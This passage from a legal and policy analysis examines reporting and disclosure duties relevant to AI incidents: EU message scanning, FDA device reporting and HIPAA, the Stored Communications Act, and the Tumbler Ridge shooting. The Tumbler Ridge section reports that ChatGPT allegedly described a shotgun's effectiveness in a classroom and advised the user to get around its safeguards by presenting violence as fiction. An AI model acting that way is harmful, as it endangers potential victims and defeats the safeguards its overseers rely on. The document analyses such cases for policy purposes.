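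The AI Act lets the Commission request information from developers of general-purpose models. A specific request could fulfil some of the functions of the coordinator's request under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, but it would support the Commission's supervision of the law rather than independent research.

### The temporary rule on scanning messages

The EU has also tried permitting processing without requiring it. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate law, protects the confidentiality of communications between people and has covered webmail and messaging apps since December 21, 2020. Some of these services had been scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse. Facebook switched off its detection tools in response to the change, while Microsoft kept its own running, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Child abuse detection scaled down in face of EU privacy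 rules* (2020).

NCMEC, the US center that collects companies' reports of child sexual exploitation, recorded a 58% fall in reports concerning the EU in the first 18 weeks after the legal change. It attributed the fall to the change but acknowledged that many factors can affect the figures.

In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive that allowed companies to scan but didn't require them to. The GDPR still applied, so each company needed a lawful basis. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists the bases that five companies claimed. Google relied on vital interests and legitimate interests, LinkedIn and Microsoft on a public task, and Meta and Yubo, a social app, on all three. None cited a legal obligation, as one would expect when scanning is voluntary.

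Some of these choices are hard to reconcile with the *Meta* judgment, in which the Court thought it unlikely that a private social network had been entrusted with a public task. The companies might answer that removing abuse from their own services serves their business, unlike collecting evidence for the police. The Commission took no position in its report on how companies applied the law.

The derogation expired on April 3, 2026. The Commission had proposed a two-year extension, but negotiations failed and the Parliament rejected it by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said that the expiry reduced their legal certainty but that they would continue to take voluntary action (Google, *Reaffirming commitment to child safety*).

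*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that Germany's federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips about child abuse a month, although they had predicted a drastic fall. The number dropped slightly, but the police said it often fluctuated and that they could not link the drop to the lapse. Some companies had turned to other legal grounds, including the DSA and their own terms of service.

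Meister concludes that the derogation was unnecessary. The German figures don't quite prove that, because they cover one country for a short period and some tips come from sources other than company scanning. The fact that scanning continued also doesn't show that it was lawful. The Parliament's text for a new derogation, in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), states that companies have been unable to rely on the GDPR alone for voluntary detection since December 2020. In *EU Failure on Child Safety*, the IWF, a charity that campaigns for detection, describes scanning during the lapse as legally uncertain rather than expressly prohibited.

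Comparing the two gaps suggests that companies' tolerance of legal risk mattered as much as the law. In 2020 Facebook stopped scanning and reports fell sharply. In 2026 its parent company kept scanning, and at least in Germany reports held up. A permission mainly helps companies that would stop scanning without it, and the authorities can't be sure in advance which would.

The Council of the European Union adopted the new derogation on July 23, 2026, according to its *Voting result* (2026). It took effect on July 31 and runs until April 3, 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. A chatbot conversation is normally not a message between people, so an AI developer probably doesn't need this derogation, but it would likewise have to find a legal basis under the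 GDPR.

Companies that use the derogation must report each year on what they scanned, what they found and how often their tools were wrong. The European Commission's 2025 review found the results hard to compare. For 2024, Google calculated its error rate as the share of flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm, while Meta used the share of its decisions that it later reversed, which misses mistakes that nobody appealed. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. It scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide that year but didn't say how many came from the EU.

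## Medical devices: reporting duties and the health privacy exception

A US hospital can send a device manufacturer details of a patient's injury without asking the patient, even though hospital records are as sensitive as any chat log. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires hospitals, importers and manufacturers to report certain events involving medical devices. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals disclose about patients but makes exceptions for safety reports.

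Medical device manufacturers have had to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, since December 1984. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, according to the FDA's 2014 reporting rule. Researchers have therefore had decades to study what these duties achieve.

### From the hospital to the FDA

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, runs too fast and seriously injures the patient. The hospital must tell the manufacturer within 10 work days of learning that the pump may have caused or contributed to the injury. It doesn't have to prove that the pump was at fault. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA.

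The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer receives information "from any source," according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the federal regulations. The source could be the hospital's report, a call from the patient's family or an article in a medical journal. The manufacturer must also investigate the event and try to get missing details from the hospital.

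| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA, with a copy to the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
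| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or the same kind of malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health | FDA | 5 work days |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?* Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not. Individual clinicians and patients may report if they wish.

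Suppose a nurse notices the fast pump and stops it before it harms anyone. The hospital has no duty to report this near miss. But if it tells the manufacturer about the fault, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA when a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA therefore learns of some near misses without requiring witnesses to report them, but this depends on the nurse telling someone.

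The FDA has published device reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. More than 95% of them come from manufacturers (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all its products, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. The change makes reports easier to search but does not change the duty to submit them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026, *Adverse Events Centralized*).

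### An exception wider than the duty

HIPAA applies to most healthcare providers and to health insurers. They generally need a patient's written authorization to disclose health information for purposes other than treatment, payment and their own operations. eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* gives the current text of 45 CFR 164.512, which lists the exceptions.

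Under 164.512(a), a hospital may disclose patient information when another law requires it, within the limits of that law. If the pump kills a patient, Part 803 requires the hospital to report the death, so the hospital may disclose the patient information that the report requires. This exception resembles the legal obligation basis in the GDPR, since in both cases the duty to report makes the disclosure lawful.

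Under 164.512(b)(1)(iii), a hospital may also disclose patient information to a company responsible for an FDA-regulated product, for activities related to the product's "quality, safety or effectiveness." These include collecting reports of adverse events, recalling products and monitoring products already on the market. The provision applies even when no law requires the disclosure, as after the near miss, so the hospital could send the manufacturer the pump's settings and the relevant details about the patient. Under 164.512(b)(1)(i), it could send the same information to the FDA.

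The exception was originally narrower. *Privacy Regs Allow Companies Patient Records For AE Reporting, Recalls*, an article on the first final rule in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, describes disclosures to manufacturers as lawful only "under specific FDA direction or requirement." In 2002, amid concern that this condition would discourage voluntary reports, the health department removed it, so the permission no longer depended on a duty.

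This history shows that personal data can become accessible without a legal duty, although the government still had to change the rule.

The permission also limits who can receive the information. It covers the company responsible for the pump, but not a rival manufacturer that wants to check its own pumps for the same fault. An academic researcher needs a different exception, usually one that requires a review board to approve the use of records without patients' authorization. Once the manufacturer has the information, HIPAA usually stops protecting it, because HIPAA does not generally bind device manufacturers.

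### The "minimum necessary" limit

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule, 45 CFR 164.502(b), requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to disclose no more patient information than is necessary for the purpose, including when it voluntarily discloses information to the manufacturer. An engineer investigating the pump may need the patient's weight, the drug, the dose and the times at which the pump changed speed, but is unlikely to need the patient's name or psychiatric history.

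The rule doesn't apply to disclosures that the law requires, because that law determines their contents. A hospital reporting a death therefore doesn't have to decide whether each item in the mandatory report is necessary. It still can't attach the whole medical record just in case, since 164.512(a) permits only what the reporting law requires.

When the FDA asks for information that a hospital isn't required to provide, the hospital may rely on the agency's statement that it is asking for the minimum necessary, if that reliance is reasonable. The hospital doesn't have the same right to rely on a manufacturer's statement, and if it is unsure what the manufacturer needs, it may find it easier to send too little. A duty to report a fixed list of items therefore has a practical advantage over a permission to share information, even when both make the disclosure lawful.

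### Protections for those who report

If a manufacturer reports an injury from its pump, the injured patient's lawyer would want to see the report. Under section 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that they did. But this protection doesn't keep the report secret or prevent a lawsuit.

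The federal statute behind Part 803 bars private parties from using a hospital's report as evidence in a civil lawsuit unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information. Manufacturers, who file nearly all the reports, have no matching protection under that provision. Morgan Lewis warns them that the FDA's new search tools may encourage plaintiffs' lawyers to look for patterns.

The FDA removes information that identifies patients before it publishes a report, and it withholds the names of people who report voluntarily. When the FDA strengthened this protection in 1995, it still allowed disclosure in some cases, such as when both the reporter and the subject of the report consent, or in malpractice cases involving the reporter.

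### The European version

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts the main reporting duty on manufacturers. As adopted in 2017, it gives them up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. EU countries must encourage health professionals and patients to report, but the regulation places no general reporting duty on hospitals, though national law may.

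Manufacturers must also send customers a field safety notice when they correct a dangerous fault. National authorities publish these notices, so researchers can use them as evidence alongside reports of individual events.

In Europe, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents, even if no individual case would have required a report. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also prepare periodic safety reports that include sales volumes, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. These reports go to the bodies that certify devices or to authorities, so outside researchers may still lack the figures.

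### Late, missing and summarized reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, tested how well US manufacturers meet their reporting deadline. They examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

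Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the widely quoted figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, which includes those with missing or invalid dates. In total, 600,497 reports, or about one in seven, were demonstrably late, including reports of 1,004 deaths.

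Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk class.

The study couldn't establish why companies were late. Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps, attributed its late reports to a retrospective review of 2 million service records, according to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). If so, some reports were late because a company went back to look for events it had missed. The study could only measure reports that eventually arrived, so a company that never looked would have had a better record.

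The FDA has weakened the duty by granting exemptions. Under its alternative summary reporting program, some manufacturers sent quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies used the program to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017. These reports went into a database that only the FDA could search, so a surgeon checking MAUDE for problems with a device would not have found them.

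The FDA ended that program in 2019. It kept another that lets manufacturers report less serious malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which are available in MAUDE. Deaths and serious injuries are not eligible (*Medical Device Developments*). But the FDA continued some summary reporting through exemptions it didn't publish, according to a 2026 study in *The BMJ*.

According to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026), that study found that in 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had described an event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38%, it had selected "insufficient information" for the device problem. In 11%, it had wrongly labeled a summary of several events as a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count.

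The duty produces more than a million device reports a year, a volume that no voluntary scheme for AI approaches. But legal deadlines and mandatory forms don't ensure that reports are timely or informative. The FDA has had similar trouble with the safety studies it orders manufacturers to conduct after approval. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many are behind schedule or overdue.

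### What MAUDE captures about AI

Medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans, fall under the same reporting rules as pumps. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 of these devices to their MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. They found only 943 reports, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. Most of the reports concerned a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

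The reports often lacked the context needed to investigate an AI system. All of them omitted the location of the event, 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. For devices in general, these details were missing from 90.1%, 43% and 21.9% of reports, respectively. Location matters especially for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may perform worse on another hospital's patients.

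Reading the reports also showed that counting them would have made the glucose monitor look dangerous and the remote monitoring platform look safe. MAUDE listed two deaths among the 943 events, but one caller said the death was unrelated to the glucose monitor, and the other gave no sign that the monitor was involved. The remote platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

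Babic and colleagues identify a deeper problem with using incident reports for AI. A single wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model malfunctioned. If a model gives patients an 80% chance of having a disease, about one in five should turn out to be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 such patients have the disease, the model's estimates are too high. A doctor who sees only one of these patients can't discover this, and reports under Part 803 cover individual events.

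Another study suggests that serious faults can go unrecorded in these sources. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers matched devices by name, so they may have missed some reports, and a manufacturer can find a fault in its own testing before anyone else notices it. Even so, a lack of reports in MAUDE is poor evidence that an AI device is safe.

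Near misses are rare in the database too. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses.

### Why reports give no rates, and how Sentinel does

The number of reports on a device depends on three quantities:

*reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported*

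A regulator wants to know how often a device causes harm, but MAUDE supplies only the total number of reports. It does not record how many procedures were performed or devices used. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a 2026 study of a treatment for high blood pressure, could therefore describe complications but not calculate how often they occurred. The share of events reported is also unknown, and it can change when a lawsuit or news story prompts people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

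Manufacturers can supply sales figures, which help estimate how often incidents occur. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* compares yearly US sales of a gel used to protect patients during radiotherapy with the reports in MAUDE. Sales provide a denominator for the incident rate, but don't show what share of incidents is reported. If 100,000 procedures produce 50 reports, there is one reported incident per 2,000 procedures. If staff report only a tenth of incidents, the true rate is one per 200.

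The FDA's Sentinel system avoids this problem by using records of care instead of reports of harm. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program. They run it and return the totals, such as how many patients started a drug and how many of them were later hospitalized for serious bleeding. The FDA can calculate the rate of harm from these totals and seldom needs to see anyone's record.

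After the FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and announced in 2012 that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. Doctors may have been more inclined to report bleeding from a new drug. A larger FDA study of older patients in 2014 found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran, but less in the brain. The early comparison accounted for how many people took each drug but made little adjustment for differences between the two groups, so it did not settle whether dabigatran caused more bleeding.

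Sentinel's legal design is also unusual because the duty falls on the government rather than on the companies that hold the data. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system, but it didn't order insurers to join. Insurers take part under contracts, which give them a reason to cooperate, and HIPAA's public health exception permits the disclosures.

The system works better for drugs than for devices. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to extend it to devices, but an insurance claim often shows that a patient received a hip implant without identifying the model. The FDA has been developing a separate program for devices, the National Evaluation System for Health Technology. An editorial that accompanied the study by Everhart and colleagues called for more of this active surveillance, with MAUDE as a supplement.

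### What carries over to general-purpose AI

An AI law could link voluntary tips to mandatory reports, as Part 803 does. A developer would have to report serious events it learned of from any source, including a school or employer that built a product on its model but had no duty to report. The developer would have less reason to ignore tips, but it might make complaints harder to submit.

Sentinel's method could transfer to AI even more easily. AI hosts can already count uses more accurately than a pump manufacturer can. A regulator could send hosts a common set of questions and receive totals, which would reveal less about users than copies of their conversations. The regulator could also detect faults that only appear across many cases, such as a model giving worse answers in one language. Hosts would still need a reason to take part, whether payment or a legal duty.

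HIPAA's exception for manufacturers carries over less well because it covers only products the FDA regulates. Suppose a doctor's AI tool summarizes a patient's record and omits a dangerous allergy. If the tool is an FDA-regulated device, the hospital may send the developer the details needed to investigate. The exception doesn't apply if the doctor used a general-purpose chatbot that the FDA doesn't regulate, even if the same model produced the same error. The hospital would then have to remove identifying details, get the patient's authorization or find another ground for the disclosure.

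HIPAA doesn't cover most conversations about health with consumer chatbots. A user describing their symptoms doesn't normally make the chatbot company subject to the rule, so HIPAA doesn't prevent the company from disclosing the conversation. It also doesn't override other laws that prevent disclosure.

Device reporting also relies on hospital staff, who see the patient before and after a failure, can examine the device, and have professional reasons to record what happened. Someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot at home may not tell anyone, and the company may see only that the conversation ended. Health records also identify the patient, which lets Sentinel connect a prescription to the same person's later hospital stay. A chatbot account has no comparable link to what the user did next.

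Finally, Part 803 assumes a defined product with an intended use. A pump that delivers a drug too fast has clearly failed, but a general-purpose model may write fiction for one user and advise another on medication, so a sentence that is harmless in the first conversation can be dangerous in the second. A reporting law for such models would have to define which harms must be reported instead of relying on departures from an intended use. It would also have to require each report to include the model's version and settings, since a developer can change both quickly.

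## US communications law: when chatbot conversations may be given to the authorities

HIPAA does not protect most conversations with consumer chatbots, but the Stored Communications Act may. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to protect messages that people store with a service provider. If it covers chatbots, a developer that finds a user planning an attack can show the conversation to the police only if one of the Act's exceptions applies.

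### Contents and account records

Section 2702 of Title 18 of the US Code governs what a company may disclose on its own initiative. It separates the contents of communications from account records, such as a user's name, e-mail address and login times. A company that serves the public may not knowingly disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies. For account records, the ban covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity," which the statute defines as a US federal, state or local body.

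| Recipient | Contents of a conversation | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| US government body | Only under an exception or valid legal process | Only under an exception or valid legal process |
| Rival developer, researcher or other private party | Only under an exception, such as consent | Allowed by this Act, though other laws may forbid it |

If a developer bans a user for seeking help with a nerve agent, the Act lets it give the user's e-mail address to a rival developer or a university. But unless an exception applies, the developer can't volunteer the address to the FBI or to the government office that tests AI models. Congress wrote the rule this way because it was worried about government searches.

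The Stored Communications Act is a weak justification for withholding usage statistics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), the Justice Department holds that companies may share aggregate, de-identified data with the government if it contains no message contents and reveals nothing about a particular customer. A count of requests per industry would meet these conditions.

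### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act applies to two types of business, which Congress defined with the technology of 1986 in mind. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot company is either.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it is at least one. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that data sent between a person's browser and a website are electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. A prompt looks much like a search query, and in her view the chatbot's reply counts too. Federal investigators seem to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when seeking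 a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an e-mail case.

Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. One difficulty is that a chatbot user may be writing to the company itself rather than to someone else through it. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that taking bookings on its website did not make JetBlue a communications provider. A court might also see the chatbot company as the intended recipient of a prompt, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure.

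Whether the Act protects a conversation may also depend on what the company does with the data. For remote computing services, the definition of protected contents excludes material that the provider is allowed to access for purposes other than storage and processing. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' information for their own business. The digital rights group EFF has urged the California Supreme Court to overrule that decision, warning that it would let such companies voluntarily disclose what their users write. Applied to AI, the court's reasoning would have the strange effect of leaving a developer that trains its models on users' chats freer to disclose them than one that had promised not to use them.

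EFF's *Privacy* explains that the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so a private plaintiff normally couldn't get the contents of conversations directly from a provider. Yet OpenAI had to give news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In April 2026 a California judge also ordered it to give a man's chat logs to lawyers for a woman who said he was a danger to her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. These orders are hard to reconcile with full protection, but they don't settle how far the Act applies. A company that wrongly discloses contents can face a civil suit, so a cautious lawyer will still look for an exception before disclosing them.

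### Consent, self-protection and emergencies

With the user's *consent*, a company may disclose a conversation to anyone. Companies usually try to obtain consent through their privacy policies, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that lawyers often question whether this is enough. A policy that specifically describes referrals to the police gives the company a better argument that users consented than a general statement that it may share data.

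A company may also disclose what is necessary to run the service or *protect its own rights or property*. This exception suits a developer reporting someone who stole its model weights or broke into customers' accounts, but it fits poorly when a user threatens a school, because the danger is to other people.

The *emergency* exception covers that threat. The company must believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may then give a governmental entity the communications relating to the emergency, but not the user's whole history. The exception doesn't let the company send the conversation to the school. It is also poorly suited to slow-moving problems, such as a model that has been encouraging users' delusions for months.

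None of these exceptions requires a company to disclose anything. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes amending the Act to make clear that its key exceptions allow disclosure but do not require it. The proposal would also require a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to disclose contents, replacing older rules that can allow access without one.

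### How child abuse reporting combines a duty with permission

In section 2258A, Congress requires a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offense involving child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to the police. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a later one.

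Two other provisions reduce the legal risk of complying with the duty to report. Section 2702(b)(6) makes an exception to the ban on disclosure so that the company can include the contents of communications in its report, and a parallel exception covers account records. Section 2258B protects the company from most civil claims and criminal charges arising from the reporting, unless it acts with malice or commits intentional misconduct.

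This is the clearest American example of matching a duty to the barriers it meets, but it leaves the company a good deal of choice:

- If an offense seems only to be planned or imminent, the company may report it but doesn't have to.
- The company must supply its contact details and the facts of the apparent offense, but the law leaves much of the supporting information, such as the user's identity and the complete communication, to its discretion.
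- A company that hasn't found any abuse material has nothing to report.

A company could thus comply with the duty and still send a report of little use to investigators. Since 2024, a company that submits a report must also preserve the report's contents for a year, so the police have longer to seek information the report left out.

The duty to report abuse material applies to the same two types of business that the Stored Communications Act covers. If a court decided that a chatbot company was neither type, the company would not be subject to that duty or to the Act's ban on disclosing conversations. A law on AI incidents could avoid this problem by naming the developers it covers instead of borrowing the Act's 1986 definitions.

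### Why companies don't have to search

Section 2258A includes an explicit provision that companies don't have to monitor users or scan for abuse material. This is partly because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and generally requires the government to get a warrant before it intrudes on someone's privacy. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own servers for its own reasons, but a court may treat the company as the government's agent if the government makes it search.

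In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied this principle to drug tests that railroads gave their employees. Federal regulations required some of the tests and authorized others. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the authorized tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them, shown that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. Permitting a search can therefore raise the same constitutional problem as requiring it, if the government encourages it enough. But the Court upheld the tests without requiring warrants, because they served railway safety rather than ordinary law enforcement.

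*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how problems can arise after a company sends a report. AOL's automatic filter compared e-mail attachments with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It found a match for one of four images that Walter Ackerman had attached to an e-mail. AOL closed his account and sent the e-mail with its attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the e-mail and viewed all four images.

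After a private search, the government may normally look again at what the private party has already seen, but may not look further. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Denver, concluded that NCMEC had looked further, because AOL's filter had matched one image and nobody at AOL had opened the e-mail. NCMEC is formally a private nonprofit, but Gorsuch held that the special powers and duties Congress had given it made it a governmental entity, and that even if it were not one, it had acted as the government's agent. Opening the e-mail was therefore a search, and NCMEC had no warrant.

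Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts later found that NCMEC had acted in good faith. The appeals court did not hold that AOL was a government agent. De Mello Barreto explains that other courts have rejected the argument that companies are government agents when they choose to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the appeals court for the western states reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching," since companies remained free not to search.

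### What a law requiring AI companies to monitor users would face

If Congress ordered developers to scan all conversations for signs of planned violence and send suspicious ones to the police, a defendant arrested because of their chats would argue that the developer had carried out a warrantless search for the government. *Skinner* makes that argument strong, and the government could no longer reply that the developer was free not to search, which is the point that decided *Rosenow*.

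The government might reply that users have no constitutional right to privacy in what they tell a company. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to bank records in 1976, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Court has since narrowed the doctrine, protecting long-term records of a cell phone's location in *Carpenter* (2018) and a few hours of location data held by Google in *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

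Neither case concerned chatbots. In May the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie* makes protection more likely, since a long conversation about someone's marriage or health reveals at least as much as their location. The comparison is imperfect, though, because users choose what to type, while a phone records its location automatically.

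If chats are protected, the government could still argue that the search is reasonable. That argument would be strongest for a law aimed at preventing accidents and defects, as in *Skinner*, and weakest for one designed to supply evidence to prosecutors. De Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for defined catastrophic threats, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and banning the bulk transfer of other conversations. He would also require collected data to be deleted after a set period and bar the police from using it to pursue unrelated crimes.

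The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks keep records and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records that banks kept. A rule requiring developers to keep chat logs but not search them would be similar, although chats are more intimate than bank statements.

A duty limited to reporting what a company finds avoids much of the constitutional risk, but it can give the company a reason to find less. The company could stop looking, encrypt the conversations or move the model onto users' own devices, where it can't see the conversations.

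### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI says its abuse detection and human reviewers had identified her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence, and that it banned her. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police only after the shooting, and then discovered that she had opened a second account.

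In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published details of her alleged conversations with ChatGPT. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarizes the magazine's account, in which ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. These details don't establish what OpenAI's reviewers had read when they closed the first account.

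US law probably gave OpenAI a way to alert the authorities in June 2025, though it was more complicated than making a phone call. The Act's ban on volunteering account records to governmental entities didn't prevent OpenAI from giving the RCMP her name and e-mail address, because the Act's definition of a governmental entity doesn't include foreign police. The same definition made it doubtful that the emergency exception allowed OpenAI to send her conversations directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could have sent them to the FBI to pass on, but only if it believed in good faith that there was an emergency. If it thought the danger wasn't imminent, it would have had trouble using that exception and might have had to rely on her consent to its privacy policy.

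Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, allows a company to disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency threatening a person's life, health or security. A company may also disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. Like the American exception, these provisions leave the decision to the company.

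OpenAI decided under its own policy not to refer the June 2025 account to the police, and it hasn't blamed a legal prohibition. According to the blogger arcanistzed in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, OpenAI met federal officials and then told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police. OpenAI also said that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. A company can therefore start reporting more without any new law, but it can also reverse that change.

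A duty to report would have changed the outcome in June only if its threshold had been lower than OpenAI's. Under a law requiring companies to report credible and imminent threats, the reviewers would have had to make the same judgment, although the prospect of a penalty might have made them more cautious. A law requiring companies to report anyone they ban for apparently planning violence would have covered this case, along with many others in which no violence was going to happen.

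British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). Nobody can know whether that is true. The police had already visited the shooter's home because of concerns about her mental health, so a tip might have changed their view of the danger or only added to their file.

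### Canada's proposed duties

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content, including content that incites violence, and to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations," according to the summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). Companies would have to file digital safety plans with a new Digital Safety Commission. Like section 2258A in the United States, the bill provides that companies need not search proactively for content.

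Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act appears to take a softer approach to police referrals than a fixed duty to report. Companies would have to be open about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement. Publishing a threshold would let outsiders criticize it before a tragedy, which OpenAI's old arrangement didn't allow. Publication alone wouldn't stop a company from setting the threshold too high.

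The bill might do more for researchers, because it provides for accreditation and for orders giving access to electronic data. These provisions could become a Canadian counterpart to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. But the bill's specific duty to preserve certain harmful content appears in the rules for social media, not those for chatbots.

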